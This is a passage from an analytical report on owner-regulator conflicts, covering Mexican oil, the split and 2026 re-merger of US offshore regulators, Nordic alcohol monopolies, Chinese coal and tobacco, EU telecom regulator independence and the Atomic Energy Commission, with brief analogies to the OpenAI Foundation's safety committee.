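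The findings on weak institutions apply to safety regulators. A regulator without the staff to check a company's figures is only formally independent, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee may have the same weakness.

### Mexico puts the regulators back under the ministry

Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, dates from 1938, when President Lázaro Cárdenas took over the foreign oil companies. It had a monopoly on oil production in Mexico for the next 75 years. The government created a National Hydrocarbons Commission in 2008 to supervise the oilfields. A constitutional reform in 2013 ended the monopoly and let the commission auction drilling rights to private companies. The reform also gave more autonomy to the commission and to the Energy Regulatory Commission, which handled permits and prices for pipelines, fuel and electricity. In 2015 a new agency inside the environment ministry,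 ASEA, took over safety and environmental protection in the oil and gas industry. Mexico now had a state company, a ministry and several regulators, which was close to the Norwegian model.

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who took office in 2018, disliked the reform and stopped the auctions. In 2024 his party and its allies won enough seats in Congress to change the constitution, and by March 2025 his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, had dissolved both commissions. The government said this would simplify the state and save money. The energy ministry took over the oilfield commission's work, including approving Pemex's plans for its fields, and a new National Energy Commission under the ministry took over most of the rest. The energy minister also chairs Pemex's board, so the same politician leads the company and the ministry that approves its plans, which comes close to an owner-regulator.

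Mexico fits Thurber and colleagues' theory fairly well. Its separate regulators lasted while several parties competed for power, and disappeared once a single party could rewrite the constitution. Thurber and colleagues' warning that combined arrangements might not survive political change also applied to Mexico's separated one.

The 2025 changes formally left ASEA in charge of policing safety on rigs and pipelines, rather than giving that job to the ministry that runs Pemex. But the president appoints both the environment minister and the energy minister, so a dispute between ASEA and Pemex can end up with the president.

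Pemex has a poor safety record. In June 1979 its Ixtoc I well blew out in the southern Gulf of Mexico. The leak lasted almost ten months and released about three million barrels of oil, some of which reached Texas. When Americans sued, a U.S. federal court held in 1982 that Pemex was immune as part of a foreign state, a protection that private oil companies did not have.

More recent accidents happened while Mexico had separate regulators. In July 2021 gas from a leaking underwater pipeline burned on the surface of the sea near a Pemex platform. The next month a platform fire killed at least five workers, and another killed at least two in July 2023. Researchers using satellite images estimated that a Pemex platform released about 40,000 tonnes of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, over 17 days in December 2021. Pemex disputed this.

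ASEA had existed for six years by 2021, so a separate safety agency was evidently not enough to make Pemex safe. Pemex had about $100 billion of debt at the end of 2024, and many of its platforms are old. The government had repeatedly given it money to meet its payments. A fine on Pemex therefore comes mostly out of the national budget, as in Kornai's account of firms that expect a rescue, while an order to replace old equipment competes with debt payments. It is too early to say whether the 2025 changes have made Pemex less safe, and its long decline would make any effect hard to see.

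### An American agency with the revenue but no oil company

The US government owns the seabed beyond the coastal waters that belong to the states, but it has no national oil company. It leases blocks to private companies, which pay for the lease up front and then pay a royalty on what they produce. From 1982 to 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased the blocks, collected the money, approved drilling plans, inspected rigs and enforced the safety rules. By 2010 it was collecting about $13 billion a year.

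On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. An estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, a study of the reforms that followed, compares the spill with that of the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled about 250,000 barrels in Alaska in 1989.

President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, but it also criticized MMS. The law required the agency to develop offshore oil quickly and also to protect workers and the environment, without adequate guidance on balancing the two. For many years, political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster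 permits had often together pushed MMS towards development. Bob Graham, one of the commission's two chairs, went further, saying the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

The commission gave examples of safety measures that MMS had proposed and then dropped. Under several presidents, MMS tried to make companies keep a documented safety management system that covered contractors as well as their own staff. The industry objected, and MMS adopted the rule only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS also wanted companies to report more about accidents, but the White House's budget office agreed with the industry that this would cost too much.

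As a result, companies had no legal duty to report uncontrolled leaks of oil and gas, or near misses that could have warned of a worse accident. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reporting of injuries. The commission thought this meant many injuries went unreported.

### What the case says about revenue

MMS is a useful case because most of the other reasons for an owner's leniency did not apply to it. The government did not own BP, so a fine took money from BP's shareholders instead of moving it between public accounts. MMS could punish a company without risking the closure of an essential public service, because other companies could take over the lease. Its inspectors and BP's managers had different employers. The remaining reason for leniency was the government's share of the income from oil, which MMS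 collected while also running the inspections. If that revenue made MMS lenient, a financial interest can have this effect without ownership of the firm.

In one respect, the OpenAI Foundation has a more direct interest in the money than MMS did, because its directors decide how to spend what the Foundation earns from its shares. MMS passed most of what it collected to the Treasury and the states, so its staff had no say in spending it.

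But the influence of the oil companies is another important explanation that the case does not rule out. An agency that mainly wanted revenue should have collected royalties diligently, and MMS did not. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the head of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight told Congress that the agency's mistakes had left billions of dollars in royalties uncollected. The commission also found that the industry had blocked new rules on how to value oil for royalties.

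In 2008, the department's inspector general reported that MMS employees had accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with employees of those companies (Newsday, 2026). Much of this happened in an office that sold oil the government had accepted in place of cash royalties, not among rig inspectors. This suggests that some MMS staff were too close to the industry, which is a different problem from being too eager for revenue. Both problems may have existed together, since politicians could want quick money from lease sales without caring much whether the agency collected every royalty correctly.

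MMS was also short of staff and expertise. In the Gulf it had roughly 55 inspectors for about 3,000 oil and gas facilities, and Graham said the regulators were "consistently outmatched". The public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan has argued in other work that the agency was largely doing what presidents and Congress wanted, which was more drilling, especially when fuel was expensive. If he is right, a separate safety agency under the same politicians might have behaved much the same way.

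Norway's record supports this doubt. The Norwegian state takes a larger share of oil profits than the American government does, depends on them far more, and owns the biggest producer, yet Norway's reported offshore death rate was lower. So a strong interest in oil revenue does not always lead to weak safety regulation, though it may when the regulator is understaffed and politicians want more drilling.

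Britain, which also taxes North Sea oil, separated the two interests after its worst offshore accident, a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. At the time, the Department of Energy both encouraged production and oversaw offshore safety. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen recommended moving safety to the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator, and the government did so in 1991. Cullen also wanted each operator to prepare a "safety case", a detailed argument that it had identified an installation's main dangers and could control them. The American commission recommended a similar approach for the Gulf of Mexico. With safety cases, the regulator relies less on finding faults itself, because the company must first explain why its operation is safe.

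### The split of MMS, and the merger of 2026

Within weeks of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide MMS into three. An Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over revenue management in October 2010. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections. The commission called the split a significant improvement but thought it still left safety too exposed to pressure for more production and lease revenue. It wanted Congress and the department to create an independent safety agency inside the department, with its own enforcement powers, but Congress never did so.

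In July 2026 the Trump administration put leasing and safety back together. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order signed on 10 July, merges the two bureaus but leaves revenue collection with its separate office. The department said the split had duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff. It also argued that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed the companies' operational failures, not the way MMS was organized.

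That is half right. The commission did blame the companies for the blowout, but it also said the structure of offshore regulation needed fundamental reform. The separate revenue office removes one of the old conflicts, since the people who collect royalties will not supervise inspectors. But leasing also raises money, because companies pay for each block before they drill, and the body that sells the blocks will again decide how strictly to police them. The order also says the merger will help the department advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which resemble the development goal that the commission thought had crowded out safety at MMS.

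Views of the merger mostly follow people's interests. Newsday reported that the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, said two overlapping agencies could cause inconsistencies and delays, while an environmental campaigner called the merger "yet another handout to the oil industry". The department says all the safety rules it introduced after 2010 remain in force. On 3 August the new agency proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Oil and Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule* presented the changes as advancing American energy dominance while keeping strong safety oversight.

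The order requires the agency's director to report within a year on measures to expand and modernize inspections. The department already carries out about 12,000 inspections a year on nearly 1,300 offshore structures. The number of inspections could stay the same even if inspectors became more reluctant to shut down a rig, so the merger's critics would learn more from how often the agency orders companies to stop work, and for which violations.

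## When have public owners been stricter than private ones?

The Swedish government owns almost every shop in Sweden that sells wine and spirits to take home, through a company whose stated purpose is to reduce the harm that alcohol does. The shops close on Sundays and charge the same prices everywhere. Hart and colleagues' case for public ownership depends on an owner that wants something other than revenue, and the Nordic governments with alcohol shops are the best-studied owners of that kind.

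### How the Swedish monopoly works

Sweden's Systembolaget dates from 1955 and is the only retailer, apart from bars and restaurants, allowed to sell drinks stronger than 3.5% alcohol. *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* (Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues, 2018) describes its rules. It answers to the Ministry of Health and Social Affairs and operates without a profit motive. It had 436 shops at the time, open about 50 hours a week, and would not serve anyone under 20, although bars could serve people at 18. It sets each price by adding a fixed charge and 19% of the wholesale price before alcohol tax to the wholesale price. Norway, Finland and Iceland have similar shops.

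The Swedish state taxes each bottle of alcohol whoever sells it, so it probably gives up some tax revenue by keeping its own cautious shops rather than allowing private shops that would sell more. The loss is small, because alcohol taxes make up only about 1% of the government's income.

When a retailer limits its own sales, there are few violations or fines to count, so researchers have tested whether public ownership matters by looking at how drinking changes after a government gives up its alcohol shops.

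### What happened when governments gave up their shops

Hahn, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms*, reviewed 17 studies of 12 privatizations in seven American states, two Canadian provinces and Finland. Where a study had a comparison area, they calculated the effect as

*(I_post / C_post) ÷ (I_pre / C_pre) − 1*

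where *I* is sales per person in the place that privatized, *C* is sales per person in the comparison area, and the labels mean before and after. Suppose a state's wine sales rise from 2 litres a person to 3 after privatization, while a neighbour's rise from 2 to 2.4. The effect is 25%, because some of the state's 50% rise would have happened anyway.

Privatization raised sales of the drinks that private shops had started to sell by a median of 44.4%. Sales of other drinks fell by a median of only 2.2%, so people had not simply switched. The results varied widely, with the middle half running from 4.5% to 122.5%. Most of the American cases concerned only wine or spirits, since private shops already sold beer, and a large rise in wine sales is a much smaller rise in total drinking. Many of the states that privatized wine had also started well below the national average for wine, so some of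 the growth may have been catching up.

In Iowa, the estimated effect of privatization depended heavily on the method. One research team found that wine sales rose by 93% after the state privatized them in 1985. Another found a three-year spike but a long-term rise of 0.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hahn and colleagues thought the results might differ because the teams used different models and periods, and because the first team counted wine coolers as wine.

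Evidence on harm is thinner. Deaths from liver cirrhosis and night-time car crashes in Iowa fell slightly after privatization, but the researchers had no comparison state. The most useful case is a change in the opposite direction. In 1977 Sweden took medium-strength beer out of grocery shops, which cut the number of outlets from 11,550 to 300. Over the next four years, hospital admissions for alcoholism and related conditions fell in every age group, by 20% among people aged 10 to 19. Motor vehicle crashes fell too, but assaults rose in three of the four age groups, and many of the changes were too small to rule out chance.

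Later studies mostly agree that drinking rises when governments weaken or end alcohol monopolies. *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*, from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, counted 13 studies of such changes, most of which found more drinking or more heavy drinking afterwards. Households in Washington State bought 26% more alcohol from shops after the state privatized its liquor stores in 2012. Drinking in Poland rose by about 9% after 1990, although Poland was also leaving communism at the time. The research has weaknesses. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of reviews, reports "low quality" ratings for two earlier reviews that reached the same conclusion.

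Stockwell and colleagues estimated what would happen if Sweden closed Systembolaget. They first used the views of Swedish experts and evidence from privatizations elsewhere to predict the number of shops, their opening hours and their prices. They then used published research to estimate how much each change would raise drinking, and added the effects together. They calculated the resulting deaths in two ways, from international data on the risks of drinking and from the past relationship between drinking and deaths in Sweden.

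| | Private liquor shops | Grocery shops |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outlets (assumed) | +200% | +1,500% |
| Opening hours, Monday to Saturday (assumed) | +44% | +68% |
| Price of the cheapest beer (assumed) | −19.9% | −24.9% |
| Alcohol consumption per person | +20.0% | +31.2% |
| Extra deaths a year, from international data | 763 | 1,234 |
| Extra deaths a year, from Swedish data | 850 | 1,418 |
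| Extra hospital stays a year | 10,859 | 16,118 |

The two methods give similar numbers of deaths, but their agreement is weak evidence because both start from the same estimate of extra drinking. The Swedish method also gives a wide range, from 334 to 1,444 deaths in the first scenario. The assumption about outlets is probably the weakest, because no country in the research had increased its outlets by close to 1,500%. Stockwell and colleagues extrapolated from a much smaller change in British Columbia, assuming that each new shop would have less effect than the last. They did not account for private shops checking customers' ages less strictly, which would have raised the totals.

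A larger difficulty is that privatization usually loosens the rules as well as changing the owner, so the estimates combine the effect of losing a restrained owner with the effect of looser rules. A government could sell the shops and still license only 436 of them, close them on Sundays and fix their prices. Hahn and colleagues quote an earlier review which noted that privatization could even mean moving from a commercially minded public company to heavily regulated private ones. But ownership and rules may be hard to separate in practice, because private shopkeepers, unlike Systembolaget, would have a reason to lobby for Sunday opening.

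### Chinese coal mines

In 2007 at least 3,598 people died in Chinese coal mines, compared with 34 in the United States. China produced a little over twice as much coal, so its death rate per tonne was almost 50 times higher.

In the mid-2000s, official figures put the death rate at about one per million tonnes in the large state mines, about two in smaller mines run by local governments, and more than five in township and village mines, many of which had private operators. These figures suggest that the state was by far the safest owner, but several differences between the mines make that doubtful.

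Size and machinery are the most important factors. Suppose two mines each dig a million tonnes a year, one with 500 workers and modern machines and the other with 5,000 workers and hand tools. If one worker in a thousand dies each year at both, the first mine has 0.5 deaths per million tonnes and the second has 5. The second looks ten times as dangerous by this measure, although each miner's risk is the same. The state owned most of the mechanized mines, so comparing deaths per tonne favours state ownership.

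According to testimony at a 2004 U.S. congressional hearing, the Chinese government had some control over safety in large state mines but virtually none in small private ones, where most fatal accidents happened. Many township mines, however, had close ties to local governments, so they are a poor example of private ownership.

Geology probably made the state mines more dangerous, since many were older and deeper, with more gas. Underreporting would also make them look worse by comparison if small mines found it easier to hide bodies and pay off families. An expert quoted at the same hearing estimated the national rate at 12 deaths per million tonnes, while the official total of just over 6,000 deaths in 2003 works out at less than four.

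Comparing the same state mines under different managers avoids most of these problems. Jia and Nie (2017) did this in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*. In March 1998 the central government handed the management of its key coal mines to the provinces, and in February 2001 it set up a national agency that took back safety supervision. Their 2011 working paper, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, finds that death rates in these mines were sharply higher from 1998 to 2000, while the provinces were in charge, than in the years on either side.

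Jia and Nie explain the rise with a model of a province that decides whether to let a mine use a dangerous but more productive method. It agrees when

*s·t·[(1 − φ)·y_bad − y_good] + b > m·p·R*

The left side is what the province gains. *y_bad* and *y_good* are the mine's output with the dangerous and the safe method, *t* is the tax rate, *s* is the province's share of the tax, and *b* is the bribe. φ is the fraction of output that the two sides lose by arranging an illegal deal. The right side is what the officials risk. *p* is the chance of an accident, *m* is the chance that it comes to light, and *R* is the future income and power they would lose. A larger revenue share makes a deal more likely, and a press that reports accidents makes it less likely.

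Illegal deals should be easier for a safety governor who is a native of the province and has friends there to trust. During the three years of provincial control, death rates were about twice as high in provinces with native safety governors as in the others. There was no sign that Beijing had sent natives to the more dangerous provinces. Still, provincial control may not have caused the whole rise, because coal prices were low in those years and many state mines were short of money for repairs.

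The state owned all of these mines throughout, so these results show that the level of government in charge mattered a great deal. The research on Chinese accounting fraud found a similar difference between locally and centrally controlled companies.

China's coal safety has improved enormously since then. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, thinks it almost impossible that the official figures hide a failure to improve. He gives some of the credit to economic development, a changing labour market and a healthier coal industry, but says the state's commitment was central to at least the speed and size of the change. Much of this came from the state acting as a regulator and closing small mines that it did not own.

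### Tobacco

Tobacco suggests that public owners are not strict by nature. Cigarettes kill up to half of the people who smoke them, yet according to the Pulitzer Center (2023), companies wholly or partly owned by governments make more than half of the world's cigarettes. Eighteen governments hold at least 10% of a tobacco company, and 11 of them hold a majority.

China has the largest state tobacco monopoly. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration licenses cigarette sellers and enforces the tobacco laws, while the China National Tobacco Corporation makes the cigarettes. They have the same leaders and are in effect one organization with two names, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a government regulating a firm it owns. Tobacco taxes and profits reached about 1.4 trillion yuan in 2022, roughly 7% of the national budget.

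China joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2005 and gave its tobacco monopoly administration a seat on the body meant to carry it out. Twenty years later, Chinese cigarette packets still had written warnings but no pictures, and the country had no national smoke-free law, though several big cities had their own. A private industry might have lobbied just as hard, but only from outside the government.

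Hogg, Hill and Collin ask in *State-ownership of tobacco industry* whether state ownership is a "fundamental conflict of interest" or a "tremendous opportunity" for tobacco control. A government that owns the cigarette maker could order it to advertise less or shrink, which no private board would do voluntarily. Few governments seem to have tried this. There is also little research on the subject, which Hogg told The Examination, a health news site, was remarkable.

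Better evidence shows that selling the companies can increase smoking. The Examination cites research by the US National Cancer Institute, which found that smoking boomed in several former Soviet countries in the 1990s after they privatized their cigarette monopolies without effective tobacco laws. The new owners improved the factories and the marketing. The old monopolies had sold fewer cigarettes partly because they were badly run, so their lower sales are not evidence of concern for health.

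Ethiopia took 11 years to ratify the WHO's tobacco control treaty and pass a tobacco law. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists the government's ownership of the country's only tobacco producer and a lack of political commitment among the causes. In Vietnam, where the state owns most of the tobacco industry, the health ministry had to negotiate a proposed law with the ministries of finance and trade, according to *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* (Higashi, Khuong and colleagues, 2011). Vietnam passed a tobacco law in 2012.

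Thailand is the main exception. Its finance ministry owns a cigarette monopoly, yet the country banned tobacco advertising around 1990 and in 2019 became the first in Asia to require plain packaging. Its health ministry led the campaign for these laws and had no responsibility for the monopoly's profits.

### Air pollution in China

The evidence on pollution is more favourable to state ownership. Liang and Langbein (2021), in *Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance?*, compared Chinese provinces and found that sulphur dioxide emissions were lower where state-owned enterprises were more dominant. But the effect was statistically significant only in provinces with few corruption investigations. They also found no sign that rewarding officials for meeting targets strengthened the effect.

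The result on corruption is ambiguous. A province may have few investigations because its officials are honest, which would mean state ownership works where government works well. It may also have few because nobody is looking for corruption, which would make the result harder to explain. Comparing provinces also can't show that the state firms themselves were cleaner, since provinces with many state firms may have different industries or regulators.

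Comparisons of firms give some support to the idea that public owners can be stricter than private ones. *State Ownership, Environmental Regulation, and Corporate Green Investment* found that Chinese state-owned enterprises increased their environmental investment more than other firms after China tightened its environmental law in 2015. Hsu, Liang and Matos (2021) studied listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017 and found that state-owned ones were more responsive to environmental issues.

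Eaton and Kostka (2017) are much more critical of the companies that China's central government owns. They argue that "central protectionism" of national champions, together with weak environmental agencies, gave these companies the motive and opportunity to evade the rules. Six of the companies, in power, oil and gas, accounted for 62% of the 2,370 reported violations in their count for 2004 to 2016. The count is weak evidence about whether private firms would have done better, because these companies are among the largest in the world and it includes no private comparison. It does show that central ownership, which was associated with better behaviour in accounting, was not enough to ensure compliance in industries with so much money at stake.

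These findings can all be true, because a state firm may spend more on filters when the government makes cutting pollution a priority and still escape punishment when it breaks a rule.

### What the strict owners have in common

Three features might separate the strict owners from the lax ones, and each corresponds to part of the earlier model, in which an owner-regulator halts an activity when *H > D + w·s·V*. A legal mandate that puts preventing harm above revenue should reduce *w*, the weight the owner puts on its own money. Revenue that is small compared with the owner's budget corresponds to a small *V*. Harm that is easy to measure and see makes it difficult for anyone to pretend that *H* is low.

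| Case | Mandate against harm | Revenue for the owner | Harm | Owner's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish alcohol shops | Strong | Small | Well measured | Strict |
| Chinese tobacco | Weak | Large | Well measured, but decades late | Lax |
| Chinese key coal mines under the provinces | Weak | Large for some provinces | Sudden, but possible to hide | Lax |
| Chinese state firms and air pollution | Moderate | Varies | Increasingly well measured | Mixed |

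The mandate is the explanation with the best evidence, because some cases have the same product, or even the same owner, but a different mandate. New Hampshire, like Sweden, sells spirits through government shops, but state law requires its liquor commission to optimize profits. The commission has therefore built large shops beside the motorways to attract drivers from states with higher prices. Spirits sales per resident are the highest in the United States, partly because of these visitors. The Swedish government owned Vin & Sprit, the maker of Absolut vodka, until 2008, and ran it as a commercial exporter while Systembolaget discouraged drinking in Sweden.

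A mandate may partly reflect what politicians already want. Stockwell and colleagues note that all the parties in Sweden's parliament support restrictive alcohol policies, with varying enthusiasm. If that support faded, parliament could rewrite the mandate. The OpenAI Foundation's safety duty also depends on people willing to act on it.

A mandate is easier to follow when little revenue is at stake. In the model's example, where *D* was $200 million and *V* was $400 million, a mandate that cut *w* from 0.25 to 0.05 would lower the owner's threshold from $300 million to $220 million. If the firm were worth ten times as much, the threshold under the same mandate would be $400 million, which is higher than the $300 million for the smaller firm with no mandate. But revenue alone doesn't determine how strict a public owner is, as Norway's oil industry showed.

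Visible harm seems to do the least, by itself, to make public owners stricter. The evidence that smoking kills is very strong, but the deaths come decades after the sale, while the tax money comes at once. Coal mine explosions are sudden and easy to count, so they embarrass officials more, but a government that owns mines may also control the news about them. Communist Party newspapers in China cover accidents at state mines less than accidents at private ones, while the country's more independent newspapers cover both about equally.

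## Does separating the regulator from the owner end the leniency?

A mandate to prevent harm keeps an owner strict only while the people in charge want to follow it. Separating the regulator from the owner should work whatever the owner wants, because it gives regulatory decisions to people who are not responsible for the firm's revenue. The evidence suggests that separation reduces favouritism, but that setting up a separate regulator by law is not enough.

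### What separation requires

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) is the main international advice on the subject. It calls for "a clear separation between the state's ownership function and other state functions" that affect the firm's market, especially regulation and policy-making. It also advises governments not to exempt their own companies from laws that bind private competitors, and to keep politicians off the board of any company whose operating conditions they can influence. Mexico's energy minister chairs Pemex, contrary to that advice.

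The OECD recommends separating the regulator from the owner, but governments can ignore this advice without penalty, and the OECD acknowledges that countries differ considerably in how far they follow it. The main reason for the recommendation is fair competition between state and private companies, so it applies to safety regulators only by analogy.

The guideline on separation does not describe how to build a separate regulator. Five features matter most in practice, because each blocks a different way of putting pressure on one:

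- Legal independence. If a law sets up the regulator and lists its powers, a minister who dislikes its decisions has to persuade the legislature to change the law.
- Its own budget. A ministry that pays the regulator can punish it by cutting its grant. Fees from the industry avoid this, although a regulator that lives on fees may become too attached to the companies that pay them.
- Fixed terms for its heads. They can then make an unwelcome decision without losing their jobs the next week.
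- No instructions from the owning ministry. The minister may still set general policy, but not tell the regulator how to decide a particular case.
- Published decisions. If the regulator gives its reasons, including its reasons for not acting, outsiders can check whether it treats state and private firms alike.

### Telephone companies and their rivals

Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, tested whether features like these make a difference. They studied telephone companies in the 15 countries then in the European Union. Most of these countries opened their telephone markets to competition in January 1998, when many governments still owned all or part of the old monopoly.

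A new telephone company depended on the old one to complete calls to customers on the old network, and had to pay it a fee per minute, called the interconnection rate. At first these fees could take half of a new company's revenue. A change of a few per cent could decide whether it made a profit, according to the economist Martin Cave, whom Edwards and Waverman cite. A regulator could therefore favour the old company by letting it charge a high fee.

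The fee is a better measure of favour than a count of fines, because it does not depend on how many rules the company has broken. EU law required fees to reflect costs, but national regulators had the final say and could choose between several methods of calculating costs, so they could favour the old company without being openly biased. The cost of a telephone network depends mostly on how closely together its customers live, but fees had little relation to that. Average fees also halved between 1998 and 2003, from 1.45 to 0.71 eurocents a minute, although Edwards and Waverman found no change in costs that could explain the fall.

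They collected the fee for a local call in each country every year from 1997 to 2003, which gave 101 observations after a few gaps. They also scored each regulator on 12 formal features, with up to one point for each. The features include fixed terms, funding from industry fees, adequate staff and money, a role for the legislature in appointments, and whether the regulator shared its work with the government. Scores ran from 1.5 in Austria in 1998 to 10.25 in Italy in 2003. The index has no item for published decisions or for a ban on ministers' instructions. Their preferred model is:

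*R = α + β₁U + β₂S + β₃I + β₄(S × I) + year + error*

*R* is the fee in eurocents per minute, *U* is the share of people living in towns (a rough control for costs), *S* is the state's share of the company and *I* is the independence score. The year terms account for the general fall in fees across Europe. If *S* goes from 0 to 1, the fee changes by *β₂ + β₄I*. So β₂ measures the favour that a wholly state-owned company would get from a regulator with no independence, and β₄ measures how much of that favour each point of independence removes.

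Edwards and Waverman estimated the model in two ways, one of which is meant to correct for unmeasured differences between countries. The simple estimate gives β₂ = 1.757 and β₄ = −0.199, and the corrected one gives 2.618 and −0.344. The table shows how much more these estimates imply a wholly state-owned company could charge than a wholly private one. The countries only illustrate the scores, since Luxembourg's company was the only one still wholly state-owned in 2003.

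| Independence score | Example in 2003 | Extra fee, simple estimate | Extra fee, corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Belgium | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| 5.5 | Luxembourg | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 6.5 (about average) | France | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 7.5 | Greece | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 8.5 | Ireland | 0.07 | −0.31 |

With an average regulator, the corrected estimate of the extra fee is 0.38 eurocents a minute, more than a third of the average fee over the whole period (1.07). A rival that sent a billion minutes of calls to the old network each year would pay an extra €3.8 million. One more feature of independence would remove about nine-tenths of the extra fee. By the simple estimate, this would take between two and three more features.

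EU law already required every member state to make its regulator legally independent of the telephone companies and to keep regulation apart from control of any company it still owned. The extra fee in the middle row appeared in countries that were supposed to have separated the two roles. Some arrangements for who appointed the regulators, how long they served and who paid them did reduce the fee.

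### How far to trust the telephone result

Countries that create independent regulators may differ in other ways that also affect fees. Edwards and Waverman worried most about informal traditions. Britain's regulator scored only 5.75, yet most experts considered it the EU's model of independence. Countries where ministers often interfere may write stronger formal rules to reassure investors. If so, some of the high scores belong to countries with more interference, and the simple estimate understates how much the rules help.

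To correct for this, they replaced each score with a prediction based mainly on whether it fell in the lowest, middle or highest third of the sample. The correction is weak because the thirds come from the same scores. If a country wrote much stronger rules to make up for poor practice, it would move into a higher third and the bias would remain. In the bottom row of the table, the corrected model also implausibly predicts that a regulator would hold a state-owned company to a lower fee than a private one. This probably reflects the model's straight-line assumption more than any real strictness.

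The bias could also run the other way, if governments that believed in competition both strengthened their regulators and pushed fees down. But such governments would presumably have wanted low fees after selling their shares too, and where the state owned nothing, more independent regulators did not set measurably lower fees. This makes the bias less likely and suggests that independence mattered only where the government had money at stake. However, few of the countries had wholly private companies for the whole period. Edwards and Waverman mention American research on private telephone companies, which found that prices did depend on whether regulators were elected or appointed.

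The estimates are also less precise than 101 observations might suggest, because the data cover only 15 countries and many fees and scores stayed the same from one year to the next. When Edwards and Waverman used only the data for 1997 and 2003, the main effects were about the same size but significant only at the 10% level. When they compared each country with itself over time, an extra point of independence went with a fee about 0.22 eurocents lower, but ownership and the other variables changed too little within countries for them to estimate much else this way. An earlier study by Johannes Bauer of the same 15 countries in 2000 also found higher fees where the state owned more of the company, but no clear effect of independence. Edwards and Waverman give it little weight because it had only 15 observations.

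A rough check on the published figures suggests that the favour had become small by 2003. Fees that year averaged 0.59 eurocents in the five countries where the state had sold all its shares, and 0.77 in the other ten. Excluding Finland lowers the second average to 0.69. Finland had by far the highest fee, although the state owned only 19% of its main company. The advantage of state ownership was probably larger in the late 1990s, when all fees were higher.

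The result concerns prices, where separation may work better than it does for safety. A telephone company that pays too much knows it at once and can bring a dispute to the regulator. People living near a badly run plant may not know that they are in danger, so a safety regulator has fewer well-informed complainants to hold it to account.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States separated the roles in a much more dangerous industry. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme, including its weapons laboratories and factories. A 1954 law allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, says this left one agency responsible for building weapons, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from radiation.

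The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned and regulated its own plants, but it promoted and regulated private power stations without owning them, much as the Minerals Management Service did with offshore oil. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under their own director, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and safety. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee is in a similar position, because it belongs to the board that holds the shares.

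By the 1960s a growing number of critics thought the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak, according to the NRC. In 1971 a federal appeals court said that the AEC's way of applying a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". Long hearings in 1972 and 1973 on whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown revealed doubts among the AEC's own experts. By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted one agency to promote it and another to regulate it. Supporters may have hoped that the public would trust a separate regulator more.

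In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC. Two new agencies replaced it in January 1975, the NRC for safety and the Energy Research and Development Administration for the rest of its work. The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Both the NRC and the department survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the two agencies' own historians.

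Outside judgements of the NRC's independence have been mixed. In 1979, after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. It concluded that the NRC, as then organized, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. This is not very surprising, since many of the AEC's regulatory staff had moved to the NRC, and four years may have been too short for attitudes to change.

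But a similar problem appeared in 2001, when NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, then agreed to let it run until February. When it did shut, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC had no stake in the owner, a private company, and no duty to promote it. So even an independent regulator can give weight to *V*, the value that a firm loses by halting.

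The 1974 law separated regulation from promotion, but it did much less to separate regulation from ownership. The weapons factories that the AEC had owned went to the research agency and then to the Department of Energy, which mostly continued to police their safety itself. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for them, but the board can only make recommendations.

### What separation leaves in place

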